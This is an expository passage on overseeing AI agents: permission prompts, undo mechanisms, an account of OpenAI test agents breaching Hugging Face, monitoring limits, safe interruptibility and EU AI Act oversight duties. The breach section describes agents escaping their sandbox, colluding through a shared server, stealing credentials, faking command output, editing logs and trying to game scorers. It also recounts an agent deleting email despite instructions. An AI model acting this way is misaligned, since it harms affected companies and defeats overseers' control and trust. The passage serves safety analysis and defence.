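Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file cannot switch it on, which prevents a stranger's code from loosening the permissions of whoever downloads it. The new default makes usage data harder to interpret, because a user who lets the agent run freely may just not have changed the settings.

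### Setting the rules in advance

Another way to reduce requests is to let people decide once, by writing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

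One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and left the other ten to the participant. The third group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
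|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule.

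The rule-writing group saw only the actions that their rules had not already settled, so its approval rate is hard to compare with the other groups'. This cannot explain the whole result, because the share of overreach blocked counts all seven actions for everybody. Recruitment and chance are more serious concerns. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-reviewed group did not.

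In the second group, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so a person had approved each one that went ahead. These participants answered little more than half as many requests as the first group, but there is no sign that they used the time saved to judge the remaining ones better. Reducing the number of requests may not be enough if people cannot tell which ones to refuse. Since the session took only about 11 minutes, the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue that builds up over months.

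Some people may also have been generous rather than careless when they approved requests. In all three groups, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked it to. Yan counted the call as overreach, but many travellers would have welcomed it. Letting the assistant post publicly that the user is away from home is harder to defend, but about half of the people in the rule-writing group who saw that request approved it.

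The available products give people few options between constant permission requests and a reviewer they cannot control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. They looked for systems that require little effort from users, state their rules precisely and enforce them predictably. None of the 21 fully met all three criteria, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

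The commercial agents usually allowed changes. But once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw that access from the session. In the Claude chatbot, they selected "Needs approval" for email, and the agent still created a draft without asking. They tested the products in May and June 2026, so details may have changed, and they could not see the internal code. An agent is not fully interruptible if the user can stop its current action but cannot withdraw the permission to repeat it.

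### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

Yan begins with an incident in which all of these controls were missing. An AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Both instructions were text that the model could fail to follow, and the harness did not enforce either.

A dependable stop has to work from outside the model, for instance by ending the program or cancelling the password the agent uses to reach the inbox. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Even a dependable stop takes time to use. If an agent deletes two messages a second and its owner needs five minutes to reach the computer, it will delete 600 messages before the owner can stop it. Whether those messages can be recovered depends on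 how the system was built.

The simplest protection is to separate test data from live data. The researcher could have tried the agent on a copy of her inbox, without giving it the password for the real one. Withholding the password is essential because an agent that can reach both inboxes may confuse them. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to restructure a production database, the live one that a service depends on. Tests on a copy can miss problems of scale if, for example, the copy has 50 messages and the inbox has 50,000. The agent must also eventually work on the real inbox to be of any use.

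A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state that people can restore. With hourly snapshots, restoring the latest one loses half an hour of work on average, including work unrelated to the mistake. Restoring a whole inbox from a snapshot would also remove any mail that had arrived since it was taken, so it would be better to copy back only the missing messages.

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, takes a snapshot before every command. It then runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records which files the command changes, what secrets it reads and where it tries to connect. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In the "make clean" example, the report would list the deleted source code, which does not appear in the command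 itself.

On tasks with harm hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, 7.8 percent of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3 percent for each of six existing systems, one of which was auto mode running on other companies' models. Caper blocked only 1 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a broader set of 682 tasks designed by other researchers, the harm rate with Caper was 6.7 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the best of the other systems. The authors built the first test themselves, and each system attempted each task only once, but the gap is plausible because Caper's reviewer has evidence that the others lack.

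Caper can undo only what happens inside the sealed copy, so it cuts off the network while the command runs. The researcher's email was presumably on a mail provider's server, so a snapshot of her own computer would not have restored it.

### Delays, undo windows and repairs

For effects outside the computer, designers can use delayed commitment, in which the agent prepares its changes but the live data stays the same until somebody approves them all together. YoloFS, one of the systems that Wu and colleagues tested, does this for files. The agent works on a staging copy, and a person reviews the changes before they take effect. For the inbox, the agent would list 600 messages to delete. The researcher could sort the list by sender and notice messages from her bank or her mother, which she would probably miss in 600 separate requests.

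The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a variation in which agents act tentatively before they have approval, and the system rolls back the changes if the person says no. The agent does not have to wait, but other people may start to rely on changes that are later rolled back.

An undo window lets an action take effect at once but keeps it reversible for a set time. A mail service that moves deleted messages to a bin for 30 days has one. The window must be longer than people take to notice a mistake. Suppose that the time to notice averages ten days and that people are equally likely to notice on any day. The share of mistakes they can still undo with a window of *w* days is:

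1 − e^(−*w*/10)

A seven-day window would save 50 percent and a 30-day window 95 percent. The agent must not be able to empty the bin or shorten the window, or a single mistaken command could delete the messages and make them unrecoverable. Long windows also keep data that people may have good reason to want deleted.

Some actions cannot be undone. Deleting an email or a leaked password does not help if somebody has already read or copied it. The system then needs a compensating action, a second action that repairs the effect of the first. For example, one of the agents in Anthropic's log uploaded an engineer's access token, a kind of password for software, to an internal computing cluster. The compensating action is to cancel the token, which makes any copies useless, and issue a new one.

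Compensation gets harder when an agent has completed several steps. Suppose it books a hotel, pays for a conference ticket and tells three colleagues that the user is coming, then finds that there are no flights. It has to write to the colleagues, request a refund for the ticket and cancel the hotel. For this it needs a log of each completed step with its booking number, and a repair worked out in advance for each step. Even then, the hotel may keep a fee, and one of the colleagues may already have booked a flight to meet the user, which the agent cannot refund. When an action's repair is expensive or uncertain, it is better to get approval first.

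### Where to spend attention

Prior approval works best for a small number of actions that are hard to reverse. If a harness requested approval only for the irreversible 0.8 percent, 10,000 actions would lead to 80 requests. At 20 seconds per request, the user would spend 27 minutes on approvals rather than 56 hours. This saving depends on the harness recognising which actions are irreversible. The text of a command may not show this, so the harness should treat doubtful actions as irreversible. Each request should also state the consequence, such as "deletes 14 branches from the shared server", because fewer requests alone may not help. In Yan's experiment, the two groups that had fewer requests to judge approved more of the overreach they saw.

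People also seem to consider plans more carefully than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans but only 3 percent of its requests for individual actions. They probably reject many of those plans because of their quality rather than their safety. But a plan to rebuild the customer database is easier to judge than a string of commands, and the user can object before the agent has done anything. Approval of a plan does not cover later departures from it, so the harness still has to check the agent's actions.

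Live monitoring suits work that can go wrong gradually. A user who sees the agent misunderstanding the task can redirect it and save an hour, and most interruptions seem to be for this purpose. Monitoring is a poor defence against a deletion that takes a second or a rare mistake late in a long turn. It also gets harder with each additional agent, since one person can supervise only a limited number at once. A user who steps in needs a stop that the harness enforces and a display of what the agent has changed so far.

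Reviewing the result afterwards is a better use of attention than approving each action when the effects stay in one place and the user can still reverse them. Code edits usually meet both conditions. The reviewer can see the whole change at once, run the tests, and return to the earlier version. About half of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they check the result after the agent has finished, but the survey did not measure how many mistakes they find. A change of several thousand lines may also tire a reviewer as much as a long series of approval requests. The review has to happen while the change can still be undone and before anyone else starts using the code.

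Work on live systems may need all three. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even in auto mode. For a change to a customer database, an engineer might approve the plan, let the agent rehearse it on a copy, and take a snapshot of the live data. The agent could then change 100 records and stop so the engineer can check them. If they are correct, the engineer could let the agent continue, and keep the snapshot until customers have used the new records for a few weeks.

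## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face: records read after the harm

A programmer can follow one coding agent's work on a screen, but in July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran tens of thousands of agents at once to test their hacking ability. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had detailed records of what its agents did, but it did not connect those records with the break-in until a week after it had ended.

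### Who noticed what

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some are probably impossible. The company meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but many found each other through a shared server that supplied software packages. They used it to post messages to each other and worked together on ways to cheat.

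| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the test and the message board; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package server fails, responders find that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
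| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents get their first data out of Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems; responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

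OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack and ended it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. The company had worked out that an AI agent system was behind it and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

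The alert two days later came more than eight days after the first data left Hugging Face. It concerned a different problem, agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating the break-in, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server. The two companies identified the source by comparing the evidence each had.

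Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The June decision is easier to defend than the July one, because network probing set off the June alert, and responders expect that from an agent in a hacking test. By 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken control of a server shared by many other runs. They repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI, like Knight Capital, had no clear rule for when to stop, and the tests resumed two days later.

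Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. During that time, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from an OpenAI store. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely the next day. It reported shutting down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, and two days later stopped all training and use of that model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found.

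### What the records made possible

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

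With both kinds of record, the researchers could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning behind it. Many agents had noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. At least one refused to take part, and a few considered reporting what others were doing, but none tried to alert a human.

The records did not settle the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool a check on how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI model assigned these labels, and the researchers did not have time to check them carefully.

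The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate when each action happened. Resets had erased parts of some transcripts. In about 7 percent of transcripts, an agent had replaced the real output of a command with false output, although all the cases METR found were small tests. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but not the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded elsewhere. Separate recording protects a log from later changes but, like the hash chain described for Horizon, does not ensure that the entries were true when they were recorded.

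Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in cases METR notes. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, so the account of the alerts comes from OpenAI alone. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and these investigations could take weeks or months.

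### More records than anyone can read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. Suppose they averaged two million. At 320 tokens a minute, a person would need:

1,300 × 2,000,000 / 320 = 8.1 million minutes

That is about 68 years of full-time work. A complete log that nobody can read makes a system inspectable only in principle.

The message board was much shorter. At 20 seconds each, one person could read its roughly 63,000 ordinary messages in about nine working weeks. But they arrived every seven seconds on average, or nearly 90 every ten minutes, a rate that would count as an alarm flood in a refinery. Many were also strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the transcripts.

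The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without the agents, but that they made mistakes a careful human would have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

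#### Automatic review

OpenAI is extending a system in which a model reads agents' reasoning and actions and notifies staff of anything worrying. The company aims to send a notification within 30 minutes. Paged staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Detecting a problem and deciding what to do could therefore take an hour, even if everything works as planned.

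OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the new message board started more than two days before the breach. However, OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what had happened, and the June alert shows that a warning does not guarantee that the agents will be stopped.

False alarms could also make staff less likely to act. Suppose a reviewer checks 20,000 runs a week, catches 80 percent of those that misbehave and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. If 1,200 runs misbehave in one week, it raises 960 true alarms and 94 false ones. In an ordinary week with no misbehaviour, it raises 100 alarms, all false. Such a reviewer would easily detect a large group of misbehaving agents, but staff might dismiss an alarm about a single agent.

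The reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the agents it reviews. METR's reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis, but was not confident it would have detected any. Using a different developer's model might reduce this risk, although models from different developers can make similar mistakes.

#### Samples and summaries

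Sampling works well for estimating how common something is. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. This helped it estimate that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

A sample is much less useful for finding something rare. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human. Even if there were six, a random sample of 30 of the 1,300 transcripts would have only about a 13 percent chance of including any of them. Staff can still use samples to check an automatic reviewer. If they read a sample of 300 runs that it passed and find nothing wrong, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate of missed problems below about 1 percent, which could still mean 200 missed problems in 20,000 runs.

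Summaries make long records readable, but they may leave out the most important fact. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. An agent reviewing the records did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second reviewing agent to check, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR found that its reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. A summary should therefore link each claim to the original passage so a person can check the most serious ones.

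#### Alerts on sequences

Some misbehaviour is visible only across several actions or several agents. Hundreds of the agents communicated by creating folders on a package server, with messages in the folders' names, and listing the folders there. Neither action is alarming on its own. A rule could raise an alarm when many supposedly separate runs write to the same place and read from it.

Such a rule catches only patterns that somebody has thought of. The agents first left messages in files, then switched to folder names after OpenAI rebuilt the server, so a rule about files would have missed the later messages. A broader rule would produce false alarms, since every agent had a legitimate reason to use the server. The system must also identify which run performed each action, which is harder when many runs share one password, as they did until early July.

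### Replaying a failure with one change

Reading a log can suggest where an agent went wrong, but not prove it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test a diagnosis by changing one action and rerunning the rest. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks whether the final records are exactly right.

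When an agent fails, a second model reads the whole run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The simulator restores the state just before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues on its own. It does this five times. As a control, it also continues five times from its *original* action, because it might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The score is:

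causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts with the change and one of five without it, the causal repair is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. The best model scored 51.3 points, but no difference between models remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. When a strong model had to change the last step instead of choosing which step to change, its score fell by 17.1 points. By contrast, in some earlier tests that compared diagnoses with people's labels, a model could score well by always blaming the last step.

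The same study measured live supervision on 87 runs, 25 of which would have succeeded without intervention. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, a supervising model received the run so far, but not its outcome, and could either let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once, and on average had to make this choice at up to 17 points in a run.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst of the five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than afterwards. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was one of the two best live supervisors. A company that chooses its live monitor by how well it explains past incidents could therefore choose badly. Live supervision is probably harder partly because the supervisor must first work out whether anything is wrong, whereas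 a model diagnosing a failure is given a run already known to have failed.

Canale and Soulis could restore the shop to an exact earlier state because it is a simulation in which the same action always has the same result. Nobody can restore Hugging Face to its state on 10 July. OpenAI could replay one agent's run in a sealed copy, but that agent had been responding to hundreds of others, whose messages would change as soon as it did something different. The study also used single agents that made honest mistakes, and kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried again, so it provides little evidence about rare failures or agents that work together to get round a restriction. The researchers had also listed the shop's irreversible actions in advance, which is much harder to do when an agent can run any command.

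### Stopping one agent and stopping a thousand

Ending one agent's program stops that agent. Ending the programs of many agents that work together can leave much of their work in progress.

The agent that started the main message board sent its notes to a new agent with a larger computing budget. The new agent then assigned work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received tasks that originated with the new agent. By then, stopping the first agent would have made little difference. When many agents stopped on 12 July, activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face the next day.

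Processes can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Some agents left behind small programs that sent information to the board after the agents' runs had ended. Others installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked every five seconds for new commands, which any agent with access could supply.

Credentials stay valid until somebody cancels them. One agent posted 14 working Hugging Face passwords to the board, where other agents could use them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server and used them to regain control of it. Cancelling a password doesn't stop the agent that was using it. After Hugging Face cut off access, one agent reasoned that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

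*Outside effects* remain after everything else has stopped. Agents had copied private data to public pages and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but stopping the agents could not make the copied information private again.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also began rebuilding the affected systems because they could not be sure they had found everything.

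A stop therefore has to work on the whole group. As with the agent that deleted a researcher's email, it also has to work from outside the model's reasoning, especially when other agents are posting their own instructions. If a responder needed ten seconds to end each of 1,200 runs, the last would continue for more than three hours and could hand its work to a new agent. It is safer to cut all the agents' network connections first, then end every run, cancel the passwords and search for anything left behind. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt tests by type of task or agent, and wants to end a test automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

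Responders also need options short of stopping everything. They could slow the agents down, remove one tool, allow them to read but not write, or pause them with their state saved. On 27 June, OpenAI could have blocked writing to the package server and let the test continue. A less disruptive option like this might have made it easier to act on an uncertain warning. But limited measures can fail against capable agents. In early July, OpenAI blocked certain requests to the server and removed the shared password, but agents were back on the internet within two days. A limited measure should come with a rule that responders move to a stronger one if the behaviour returns.

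Finally, someone has to be responsible for reversing the agents' effects. The operator has the best record of what its agents did, but often only the affected company can cancel its passwords or check its own data. The operator should keep a list of the outside systems its agents have accessed and know whom to contact at each. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause activity, notify others and approve a restart.

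### What a learner learns from interruption

Interrupting an agent that learns from experience can also affect how it behaves later. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong define a learner as safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. Its behaviour should approach what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, so it does not learn to avoid or seek interruption.

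Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for fetching a box from outside and 0.8 for sorting boxes inside. On half of its trips outside, staff call it back before it reaches the box, and it earns nothing. A robot that learns from what actually happened will value going outside at:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

It will learn to stay inside, where it earns 0.8, and so avoid being interrupted. If being called back led to a reward instead, it could learn to seek interruption.

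Another method, Q-learning, values a step by the best action available afterwards, even if the robot did not get to take it. The best action outside is to fetch the box, so going out keeps its value of 1 and the robot continues to go out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa, a similar method that uses the action actually taken, is not safely interruptible, but they showed how to modify it so that it is.

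The proof concerns the learner's long-run behavior. The learner must keep exploring, and interruptions must not be so frequent that it never finds out what it could have done. It must also be able to recover from its mistakes, which rules out a robot that falls down a lift shaft. The interruption must also work. A learner that ignores interruptions has no reason to break the stop button but no reason to protect it either, and might disable it by accident while pursuing another goal.

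Unlike the robot, the agents in ExploitGym run on language models, which can reason about a stop mechanism they have only read about. In controlled experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its main model for getting round obstacles, and that the model did so more often as training went on. If developers score every interrupted run as a failure, they may similarly reward a model for avoiding interruption. They could leave interrupted runs out of training, but then the model would not learn from the misbehaviour that made somebody stop it. It may be better to penalise the misbehaviour and neither reward nor penalise the interruption, but developers would then have to identify what the agent did wrong.

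## The EU AI Act and other rules on logs, oversight and stopping

When OpenAI's agents took control of a server, the company's own staff decided whether to continue the test. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives companies less discretion, but only over AI systems it classes as high-risk. Those systems must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee them and stop them in a safe state. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

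### Which systems the Act covers, and when

A system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). It may be a medical device or other product already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Or its developer may intend it for one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education, the courts and employment, such as filtering job applications.

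Much automation falls outside both groups. Horizon would probably not have counted as AI, because the Act's definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and an accounting program follows fixed rules. Most AI agents count as AI, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but they are not necessarily high-risk. These duties would not normally apply to an agent that fixes software tests, but they would if the same agent were sold for ranking job applicants.

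The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published a law postponing them, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

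The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The Act's requirements are general, and a standard could specify details such as which events a system should log. Authorities also presume that a company has complied if it follows a standard the EU has officially recognised. The EU wants further standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and product safety law. These are supposed to build on the first set, so any further delay to the first will also delay the second.

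The Act applies to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could buy a screening program in November 2027 and use it for years without the logs or stop control that the Act requires. Frequent software updates may bring many such programs under the Act sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

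### Who must do what

The Act divides most duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider track its performance after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events matter. The article does not require a tamper-evident log.

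Article 19, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Deployers have the same duty for the logs they control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that overseers can do five things:

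- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may pose a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

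| Duty | Article | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging | 12 | Provider |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | 19 and 26 | Whoever controls them |
| Make oversight and a safe stop possible | 14 | Provider |
| Assign competent overseers with authority | 26 | Deployer |
| Monitor the system and suspend risky use | 26 | Deployer |
| Tell people that they are subject to the system | 26 | Deployer |
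| Correct, withdraw or recall a faulty system | 20 | Provider |

The last row comes from Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, which adds that providers must give authorities access to logs on request. These articles don't give the same access to people affected by a decision. Another part of the Act gives them a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the sub-postmasters' cases showed that an explanation from the deployer is different from the record itself.

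### Screening job applicants

Suppose a retailer uses a program to score job applications. Each week the program recommends 300 rejections, and a recruiter confirms them.

A useful log would record each application's number, the program's version, the criteria for the job, the score, the recommendation, and the recruiter's name and decision. With these entries, the retailer could find every applicant a faulty version had scored. It could also see how often recruiters disagreed with the program and how long they spent on each case.

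The log might still not show whether the program discriminates by rejecting women or disabled people more often, because the retailer may not have asked applicants about their sex or disabilities. The 2026 amendment lets deployers as well as providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

The retailer also needs an overseer who can act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. The evidence it recommends includes the reviewer's name, what that person has the authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, how problems are escalated and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The retailer might authorise its head of recruitment to halt all rejections without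 asking anyone, with instructions to do so if a weekly check finds a pattern of qualified people being rejected.

Spending five minutes on each of the 300 rejected applications would take 25 hours a week, which would remove much of the program's benefit. Spending ten seconds on each would take 50 minutes, but the recruiter could do little more than confirm the score. Reading a random sample is a better use of the time. If 5 percent of the rejections are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and takes five hours to read. Without a sample, the recruiter would mostly meet applicants the program scored highly, and nobody would notice the good ones it had rejected.

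### Stopping after the rejections have gone out

Suppose the overseer discovers that the program has been rejecting qualified parents and carers because it treats a career break as a lack of experience. In eight weeks of use it has rejected 2,400 people, 120 of them because of this fault. Pressing the stop button protects next week's applicants but doesn't reverse those 120 rejections.

Switching the system off is not enough even for new applicants, because if their applications go unread until the vacancy closes, they are all in effect rejected. A safe state would hold new applications for a person to read, block unsent rejection messages and extend the closing dates.

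Delaying each rejection would make part of the damage recoverable. With a two-week delay, 600 of the 2,400 rejections would still be unsent, including about 30 of the 120 wrongful ones. The retailer would have to find the other 90 people in the log, assess them again and write to them. Some of the jobs would have gone to other applicants by then, and the retailer might only be able to offer an interview for the next vacancy.

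The articles on oversight and suspension do not require the retailer to do any of this. An overseer must be able to reverse an output, but the deployer's duty to suspend concerns future use. Keeping logs only for the minimum period could also make repair impossible. If the fault had gone unnoticed for nine months and the retailer deleted logs after the minimum six, it would have no record of the people affected in the first three months.

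EU countries could add stronger duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still lets them adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, though a rejected applicant may not count as a worker. A duty to reassess everyone affected by a known fault would take little work for an employer with good logs.

### Can people perform the check?

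In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green published a critique of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) summarises. Green concluded that such policies legitimise algorithms by relying on a human check that people cannot perform. An employer can answer complaints about its screening program by saying that a recruiter confirms every decision. If the recruiter nearly always agrees with the program, her presence makes the system look safer without making it much safer, and she may take the blame when it fails.

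Green argues that if people in general, not just lazy or badly trained overseers, are poor at catching an algorithm's errors, a rule that requires them to do so can make matters worse, because it lets organisations adopt systems they could not otherwise have justified. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* likewise complained that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

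Defenders of the AI Act can reply that the rubber stamp Green describes would breach the Act, because it requires more than a human presence. Article 14 requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system, and Article 26 requires that overseers have training, authority and support. A recruiter does not have that support if they get ten seconds per application, or if they must give reasons whenever they disagree with the program but never when they agree.

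The reply works only if somebody tests whether the oversight is effective. The retailer could add 50 invented applications from clearly qualified people to the recommended rejections and count how many of those rejections the recruiter overturns. If she overturns 40, her review has some value, but if she overturns only seven, she is doing little better than the testers who let most of a coding agent's dangerous commands through. Neither article explicitly requires such a test, but a standard could require one.

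Green's criticism seems right for a person who confirms hundreds of recommendations a week. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is unlikely to help such a person much, since people can know about a bias and still have it. His criticism applies less to tasks that people can do well, such as reading a random sample, investigating complaints or deciding whether to suspend a system after a warning. The Act allows either kind of oversight, as long as it suits the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

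For agents, even a well-chosen task may be hard. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach suits conventional systems better than ones designed to act for long periods without people. That approach relies on a system having clear boundaries when a company deploys it and fairly stable risks afterwards. An agent that finds new tools or adapts its plans may have neither.

### Four kinds of stop

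Perez thinks the law should pay more attention to the act of stopping a system, whether or not a person does it. Besides a stop button, there must be someone with the authority to use it, a rule about what evidence is enough, and a clear answer to whose knowledge counts if people disagree. He distinguishes four paradigms of interruption, in which these questions get progressively harder.

A *simple* stop is like the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can see the danger and may press the button, but this kind of stop can still fail. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. People passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

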